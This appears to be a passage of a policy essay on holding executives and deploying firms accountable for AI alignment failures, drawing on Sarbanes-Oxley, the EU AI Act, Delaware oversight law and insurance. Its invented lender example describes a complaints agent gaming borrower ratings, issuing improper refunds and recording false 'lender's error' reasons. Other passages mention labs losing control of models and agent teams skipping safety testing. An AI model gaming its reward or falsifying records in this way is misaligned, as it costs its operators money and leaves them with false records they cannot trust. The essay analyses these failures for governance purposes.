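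Six company leaders signed the accord, a statement of what companies ought to do. None of them has to sign anything in 2027 confirming that his company did it, so their signatures aren't certification in the Sarbanes-Oxley sense. The Thiokol executive who signed for Challenger's boosters at least had to vouch for specific hardware on a specific date.

### What certification changed

The evidence on whether executives' signatures improved company accounts is mixed. In June 2002, a month before the Act, the SEC ordered the heads of about 950 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that this had no detectable effect on the companies' share prices. Beverly Hirtle (2006), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studied only banks and found that their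 shares rose when their chief executives certified the accounts. Banks are hard for outsiders to assess, so a signature may tell investors more about a bank than about other companies. If so, signatures could also be informative at AI companies, which are at least as hard to assess.

Share prices can show whether a signature was news to investors, but not whether it made executives more careful, which is what a safety regulator would want to know. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (2008), by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys, comes closer to this. After 2002, companies did less to improve their profits through accounting estimates, such as how many customers would fail to pay, and more by changing the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. These tactics can cost shareholders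 more, but they don't make the accounts false, so an executive can honestly sign them.

An AI company might respond in the same way. If its chief executive had to certify that staff monitored every official safety test, researchers in a hurry could classify fewer of their experiments as official safety tests.

John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years* (2014). They concluded that the quality of company accounts seemed to have improved but that the research couldn't firmly attribute this to the Act. The effect of the signatures is hard to separate because the events of 2002 had frightened executives, auditors and investors, and Congress changed many other rules at the same time. Compliance was also expensive, especially for small companies. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and below the size at which they had to report on their controls.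 Those above it reported their profits more cautiously, but the rule lowered their market value on balance.

Prosecutors have found it hard to punish executives for false certificates. The first chief executive they charged under the Act was Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a chain of hospitals and clinics. The company had inflated its profits by billions of dollars, and all five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty. Scrushy had certified the accounts, but prosecutors also had to prove that he knew they were false. He argued that the finance chiefs had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

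A lesser-known part of the Act avoids this problem. If a company has to correct its accounts because of misconduct, the SEC can make the chief executive and the chief financial officer return bonuses and profits from selling shares, even if the misconduct wasn't theirs. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the car parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million although the SEC hadn't accused him of taking part in the fraud. This needs no proof of what an executive knew, and it seems a fairer way than prison to hold him accountable for other people's failures.

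### No penalty and no enforcer

The accord has nothing like this. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The most detailed criticism is the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. In it, Connor Martin compares the accord with the agreements negotiated by the committee he used to help run, which reviews foreign investments in American companies for national security risks. By law, those agreements had to be effective, verifiable and enforceable.

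Martin points out that the companies wrote that they "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can prove that a company has broken a belief. The companies used "will" only when they promised to meet regularly and establish standards. They also wrote that they were "committed to doing this", which is firmer, but they didn't give anyone the right to complain if they fail to do it.

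He also thinks the accord doesn't change the companies' incentives. A company in a race will spend its money on making the model more capable unless spending it on safety earns as much. Modest fines reportedly didn't change that calculation for Massey's chief executive, so a moral obligation seems unlikely to change it for anyone else.

Two technology auditors have complained about the auditors' layer. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from cheaper rivals who do the job badly. Both writers work for firms that sell this kind of assessment, so they would gain from rules that shut out competitors. They are probably right anyway, because a company that can choose its own auditor and decide how much the auditor sees will be tempted to choose one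 who is easy to please.

The accord might gain some legal force indirectly. If a company falsely tells the public that it has hired an independent auditor, a state attorney general could call that a deceptive business practice, much as Bonta does with OpenAI's earlier assurances. An attorney general could do little with "We believe each company should", but a company can plainly break a promise to "hire an auditor by 31 December". The December dates may therefore matter more than the accord itself. Any penalty for misleading people would fall on the company, though, and the executive who signed would risk only embarrassment.

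### The case for a voluntary start

The administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, an approach Vice President JD Vance praised on the day of the signing (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump gave a reason when he told reporters that the models are very complex and very hard for somebody from outside to get into. That makes safety a technical matter and leaves it to the companies' own specialists. But regulators send people in to read banks' trading books, which are also very complex.

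A better argument for a voluntary accord is that Congress hasn't been able to agree on a law, and technology has overtaken some of its earlier ideas. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the proposals of its own task force on AI had been "rendered obsolete". Companies can revise a voluntary standard in weeks. The six firms also know more than any regulator about which controls work, and the accord commits them to meet and write those standards down. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) was written for the Cato Institute, which generally favours less regulation. Londono considers the framework in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves questions unanswered.

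The signatories left room for a law, writing that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord a start. But Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as finished. The main danger of starting voluntarily is that politicians who already oppose a law can cite the pledge as a reason not to pass one. The Biden administration obtained more detailed voluntary commitments from AI companies in 2023, and three years later the companies were signing another set.

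Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley less than eight months after Enron filed for bankruptcy, so it can act quickly after a scandal. But accountants had already spent decades agreeing on what accurate accounts look like. Nobody has an equivalent standard for a well-aligned model, so a law that made executives certify one today would produce false or meaningless statements. It is reasonable to let the companies work on the standard first.

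That argument doesn't justify leaving out the signature. An executive doesn't need a settled science of alignment to state whether agents under test could reach the public internet last quarter, whether someone read the logs every day, and how many times the company lost control, which OpenAI has already counted. A short law could require the chief executive to sign a statement of that number, and leave the harder standards until somebody knows how to write them.

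## What treating alignment failures as managerial would mean for a deploying firm

OpenAI lost control of models it had trained itself. Most firms that use AI agents buy them, so when an agent misbehaves, their managers can blame the company that made it, sometimes rightly. An invented example makes it easier to see when that blame is justified, because the rules can change while the facts stay the same.

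### A complaints agent that gives money away

Suppose a lender makes personal loans in America, Britain and the European Union, and its shares trade in New York. It pays an AI developer $300,000 a year for an agent that handles complaints. The agent can refund any fee of up to $50 without approval. Borrowers rate each conversation from one to five, and every week the developer's software gives the agent the highest-rated conversations as examples to copy.

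Borrowers like getting money back, so conversations that end in a refund score well and make up a growing share of the examples. Within weeks the agent is refunding late fees to people who did pay late. The lender's system requires a reason for each refund, so the agent enters "lender's error". Over 100 days it makes 30,000 improper refunds averaging $40, which costs the lender $1.2 million and leaves it with 30,000 false records of overcharging borrowers.

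The lender wanted the agent to settle complaints fairly, but the agent pursued high ratings instead, so this is an alignment failure. Managers also contributed to it. The head of customer service chose ratings as the agent's goal, from several the developer offered, and set the $50 limit. The chief operating officer launched the agent two months early and reassigned the staff who would have read a sample of its replies. In the fourth week a finance report showed refunds tripling, but no one was responsible for investigating the cause.

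### Who would answer for the refunds

The lender could treat all this as a defect in a product it bought. It could also apply the thinking behind the rules for refineries, bank models, cybersecurity and British bankers, even where those rules don't legally cover a complaints agent.

| Approach | Who would answer | For which decision | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's defect | The developer | Letting the agent learn from ratings | The product's specification, the developer's tests and the agent's logs |
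| Process safety law | The lender; in Britain, also an officer whose neglect contributed | Launching without a written review of what could go wrong | The hazard analysis and the signed approval of the change, or the lack of them |
| SR 11-7 | The lender; inside it, the head of customer service as the model's owner, and senior managers for the quality of the checks | Using the agent without independent testing or monitoring | The validation report, its date, and a comparison of refunds with fees that borrowers owed |
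| SEC rules | The lender; also any executive who knowingly misled investors | Deciding that the failure was immaterial, or describing the controls falsely | The date managers learned of the refunds, and what the company then told investors |
| Senior Managers Regime | The lender, and the senior manager whose written duties include complaints | Failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the agent | Her statement of responsibilities, and what she asked, read and did |

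If the lender blames a defect, the developer's engineers change how the agent learns, and the lender's managers have little to explain. The developer would reply that the lender chose ratings as the agent's goal and let it spend money. NASA and Thiokol had a similar argument over the booster joint.

Process safety law would have been most useful before the launch. A refinery's hazard team would have asked what happens if the agent refunds every fee it can, and would probably have noticed that the $50 limit applies to each refund but not to the number of refunds. But the American standard doesn't cover staffing, so the chief operating officer could still have moved the reviewers to other work without a safety review.

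Under SR 11-7, someone outside customer service would have checked a few hundred refunds to see how many of the borrowers had been overcharged. That reviewer would also have needed the standing to delay a launch that the chief operating officer wanted, which is the point of effective challenge. The guidance that replaced SR 11-7 excludes AI agents, so it wouldn't call for this check.

Under the SEC's approach, the refunds matter least, because the loss is only 0.2% of the lender's revenue if that revenue is $600 million. The false records are more serious, because a regulator or a lawyer for borrowers could read them as an admission of systematic overcharging. The choice of ratings as a goal would matter to investors mainly if the lender had told them that its staff closely supervised its AI.

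Of these regimes, only the British one would give a named person a duty before anything went wrong. The FCA requires firms to investigate complaints competently, diligently and impartially, and an agent that pays whoever complains isn't investigating. Once the FCA had shown that the firm broke this rule, it could ask what the responsible manager had done to prevent the breach, and, as at TSB, relying on the supplier's word wouldn't be enough.

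The lender has its own reason to stop this agent, because the agent is losing it money. Suppose the head of customer service had instead scored the agent on keeping refunds low, and it had learned to turn away borrowers who were owed money. The finance report would have looked excellent while the borrowers bore the loss, so outside rules would matter much more in that case.

### What Article 26 asks of deployers

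Article 26 of the EU's AI Act gives deployers their own duties, but only for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use (Annex III of the Act) or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device (Annex I). National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) mentions credit assessment among the uses in Annex III. Handling complaints about fees isn't on the list, so the lender's agent is probably not high-risk. It would be if the lender also used it to judge whether borrowers were creditworthy enough for another loan. That change of purpose could also give the lender the heavier duties of a provider, the Act's term for the firm that puts a system on the market.

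According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must, among other things:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if it may be dangerous
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's logs for at least six months, if they control them

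The words "authority" and "support" give a human overseer some protection from becoming a moral crumple zone. A lender that made a junior clerk the overseer, with no power to switch the agent off, would be breaking the rule. But the duty belongs to the firm, and so does the fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Nobody can yet be fined for breaching Article 26. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force six days earlier, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. Private firms that already have a high-risk system running by the relevant date will need to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could avoid Article 26 for years by installing its credit agent in November 2027. Regulators would have to decide whether an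 agent's design has changed if its behaviour changes every week as it learns.

The Act also treats regulated financial firms as meeting the duty to monitor a system if they follow financial law's rules on internal governance, so the duty's effect would depend largely on how well those rules fit AI agents. One of the Act's duties already applies to a firm using the complaints agent, because it covers every deployer. The firm must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI. Until July 2026, firms had to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently, but the EU relaxed the duty to spare smaller companies the expense.

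### What directors owe in Delaware

Most of America's biggest companies are registered in Delaware, so the state's judges largely decide what directors owe their shareholders. Directors' duty to oversee a company comes from *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that paid about $250 million over claims that it had rewarded doctors for sending it patients. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) explains that directors can be liable either for utterly failing to set up any system for reporting problems to the board or for consciously failing to monitor a system they had.

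Under Delaware law, directors are liable for failing to oversee a risk only if they acted in bad faith. Carelessness isn't enough, because Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for it, and most do. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company rather than to the people it harmed.

*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream maker. In 2015 a listeria outbreak killed three people, and the company recalled all its products and laid off over a third of its workers, according to Foley's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors*. The board had no committee for food safety, no schedule for discussing it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholders' claim go ahead. The company's nominal compliance with food regulations did not show that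 the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, as Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) notes. Directors must try especially hard to monitor whatever is "mission critical", which includes food safety at a company that sells only food.

The Boeing 737 MAX case is closer to an AI failure because an automated system did the damage. Software that relied on a single sensor pushed down the noses of two airliners, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Judge Zurn (2021), in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*, had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that attendance at the board's first call after the first crash was optional. Boeing's chief executive repeatedly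 told the directors that the plane was safe and blamed pilots and maintenance, and nothing indicated that they pressed him for more information.

Zurn allowed the claim against the directors to proceed. She dismissed the one against Boeing's officers because the shareholders hadn't shown that the board was unable to pursue it. The directors could not defend themselves by pointing to the software, since the question was whether they had tried to learn about its dangers. The two sides settled before trial. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and Boeing set up a board committee on safety.

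That committee helped Boeing's directors in the next case. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn dismissed the claim on 13 August 2026 (*In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, 2026). The directors had discussed safety at every board meeting, and the new committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. She held that directors aren't liable "merely because a general risk materialized". Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that a warning counts against directors only if it clearly signals illegality or coming damage, it relates closely to the harm, and the directors consciously ignored it.

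This gives security chiefs a better incentive than many of them think they have. The shareholders had filled 95 pages of their complaint with routine reports to the board, but Zurn refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty (Larkin, Bookout and Bannon, 2026, *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*). Directors who ask for bad news in writing are therefore safer than those who avoid it, provided they respond.

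No Delaware court had decided a *Caremark* claim about AI oversight by mid-May 2026, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). The closest case concerned a telecommunications company whose parent allegedly gathered customer data to train AI. A judge dismissed it because the shareholder hadn't shown that asking the board to act first would have been pointless (Law360, 2024).

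A claim against the lender's directors over the $1.2 million lost on refunds would almost certainly fail, because that loss is an ordinary business risk and boards may use their judgement about such risks. Directors may not let their company break the law, so they would be in more danger in the version where the agent cheats borrowers. Even then, shareholders would have to show that the board had no system for learning about the cheating or ignored clear warnings. A company whose agents make most of its lending decisions would find it harder to argue that AI isn't mission critical.

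### Contracts and insurance

The lender might hope to recover its money from the developer. Software contracts commonly limit what the seller must pay, often to a year's fees. Under that limit, the lender would get back at most $300,000, a quarter of its loss, even if a court found the developer entirely at fault.

Akin Gump recommends that companies update their standard contracts and screen their suppliers for how they manage AI risk. For this lender, the most useful terms would give it access to the agent's logs, notice before the developer changes the model, the results of its safety tests, and prompt news of similar failures at other customers. These terms would help the lender prevent a loss, whereas a higher limit on damages would only affect who bears it. Large banks can insist on such terms, but a small lender usually has to accept the developer's.

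Under the EU AI Act, a company that supplies a component of a high-risk system must agree in writing to give the system's provider the information and technical access it needs. The July 2026 regulation added fines for companies that don't. The Act also provides for free, voluntary template terms for these contracts (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*).

Insurance may be harder to get, although recent exclusions for generative AI would make little difference to the lender. ISO, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced these optional exclusions in January 2026 for general liability policies, which cover such things as injuries and damaged property. Their definition of generative AI includes any model that learns from data and can create "content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions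 for Generative AI Exposures*. The lender's agent would fit that definition, but improper refunds don't injure anyone or damage property.

An exclusion from the insurer Berkley could matter much more. It is for insurance that covers directors and officers or professional mistakes, and Insurance Journal (2026) reports that it applies to a company's use of AI, its AI policies and procedures, and its breach of any legal duty concerning AI. If the insurance for Boeing's directors had excluded software this broadly, their insurers might have refused to pay the $237.5 million. By excluding a company's AI policies as well as the technology, Berkley treats AI as a managerial risk.

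No one knows yet how many insurers will use these exclusions, and no leading case has tested them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who defends companies in such disputes, told Insurance Journal that she expected rapid adoption, though some insurers might charge more for covering AI instead. According to Jones Day (2026), cyber or property insurance could still cover a business interrupted by an AI failure.

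A higher premium would be better for accountability than an exclusion for AI, because an insurer that covers the lender's agent has a reason to ask who reads the agent's replies, and to charge more if nobody does. But directors without insurance would have more to lose personally, so an exclusion could make them more careful or less.

### The argument for holding managers to account

The case for a managerial classification has four premises:

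1. The deployer's managers choose the agent's task, its permissions, how staff monitor it and how quickly the firm expands its use.
2. These choices largely determine whether a flaw in the model causes harm, and how much.
3. The managers could have chosen differently at a reasonable cost, given what they knew.
4. People should answer for the foreseeable results of decisions they had the authority and the ability to make.

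Therefore the managers should answer for the result when the agent pursues something they didn't intend.

The lender's case fits the first two premises well. Its managers made all four choices, and a daily limit on total refunds would have contained the loss without changing the model. The fourth premise is widely accepted, and Britain's reasonable steps standard is close to it. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise.

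The conclusion is also a little broader than the premises support. They show that managers should answer for their own choices, but the model's flaw contributed to the result too. A manager who set sensible limits and checked the refunds every week could fully explain her choices and deserve no penalty.

### Managing a model that nobody at the firm can inspect

Deployers can fairly complain that they can't look inside a model or retrain it. The lender's head of customer service doesn't know why the agent gives one reply rather than another, and she couldn't change that even if she did.

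Banks had the same difficulty with models they bought, because the vendor might not reveal its code. SR 11-7 called for banks to ask the vendor for evidence of its testing, try different inputs and compare the outputs with other sources. The lender could have tested its agent in a similar way, by sending it 500 made-up complaints about fees that borrowers plainly owed and counting the refunds. Some controls require no knowledge of the model. For example, a limit of $2,000 a day on refunds works whatever the agent's reason for making them.

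The objection is stronger when a developer changes the model without notice, because the lender's tests were run on a version it no longer uses. Small firms may also have no one who could design a good test. But they can still decide not to let an agent spend money, so managers remain responsible for giving an agent powers they had no way of limiting, even if they are excused for flaws they couldn't see.

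### When tests find nothing

Testing might not have exposed the problem. Running the lender's 500 made-up complaints before the launch would probably have produced few improper refunds, because the agent learned to overpay only after weeks of real ratings. If careful managers would have found nothing, it seems unfair to blame the lender's managers.

But the managers could have noticed the problem soon after it began. The lender's agent issued 300 improper refunds a day, averaging $40 each, for 100 days before anyone intervened, a loss of roughly $1.2 million. If someone had compared a sample of refunds with borrowers' accounts every week and stopped the agent at the first bad result, the loss would have been about $84,000 at most. A fair regulator would excuse the managers for the first week and ask them about the other 93 days.

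This reply works for failures that build up slowly, but not for sudden ones such as the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds. In those cases, permissions and backups are the only protection, and managers have to decide on both before they know what the agent might do. Monitoring can also fail if the records are misleading. Someone who read only the recorded reasons for the lender's refunds would have seen thousands of corrections that looked honest.

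Nobody can reasonably expect managers to predict everything an agent will learn, but they can say in advance how much the agent could lose before somebody noticed, and whether the firm could afford that. They should answer for those judgments instead. The longer a loss could go unnoticed, or the larger it could be, the better their reason for accepting the risk should be.

### Does blaming the deployer excuse the developer?

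Developers would like deployers to take the blame. Amazon was selling the agent involved in the Cost Explorer outage when it attributed the outage to "user error". If regulators blamed deployers for every failure, developers would have less reason to fix their models, and thousands of deployers would each have to protect themselves from a flaw that one company could remove. This is a real danger in America, where the federal government asks little of developers beyond a voluntary accord.

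Each company should have the duties that only it can carry out. The developer of the lender's agent should test whether learning from ratings leads the agent to overpay, warn customers about the results, tell them before changing the model and give them a way to stop the agent. The lender should choose a sensible goal, limit the agent's powers, check its work and stop it when necessary. The EU divides human oversight in a similar way. Providers build the oversight tools, and deployers assign trained people with the authority to use them, according to RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from an Austrian regulator.

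One company can accept some of the blame without clearing another. Courts can often hold two firms liable for the same harm and let them divide the cost. The managerial argument applies to the developer too, because someone there decided to sell an agent that learns from ratings and chose how much testing to pay for.

A division of duties can still leave a gap. Learning from ratings and the power to make refunds might each be harmless in an agent without the other. The trouble came from combining them, and neither company had clearly agreed to check the combination. Many agents also depend on more than two companies, as PocketOS's did. The lender chose to combine the two features, so it should have to name someone to test the whole arrangement, and the developer should have to give that person the necessary information.

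### A safety lead among AI agents

Teams of AI agents can have a similar gap. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared teams with single agents running on the same model. In one task, a manager agent split the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

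The agents had to choose between safety and cost, because treating 27 of the 28 test patients with sepsis at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the $100,000 budget for all 100 patients. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's programs did.

Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work. They were less likely than single agents to test the finished program or to fix any danger they found. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. When they compared runs in which agents had tested, discovered and fixed problems to the same extent, most of the gap between teams and single agents disappeared.

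Making one coding agent the safety lead, with the power to change any file, usually helped, but results varied between models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager agent. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, nor did having the agents review each other's work.

A firm that runs teams of agents could try this cheaply. It should also test the whole team, because single-agent tests did not predict how teams would behave. With Mythos Preview, the gap between team and single agent was 59 points on the sepsis task but 3 on a news recommendation task. The results may not hold for other companies' models, since all five models tested came from Anthropic. Diffusion of responsibility also explained the gap less well on the news task.

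The study shows very little about people, because none took part. The researchers took the idea of diffusion of responsibility from studies of people, including Diane Vaughan's book on Challenger, so the lead's resemblance to a senior manager, and the coding agents' resemblance to the many hands that Thompson described, aren't independent evidence. The lead could also rewrite any file itself, while a security chief often has to ask another department, and no one could fine, dismiss or prosecute the lead if it failed. The experiment therefore tested the effect of giving one agent a clear job and enough authority to do it, and can't show whether the threat of a penalty would make a human manager more careful.
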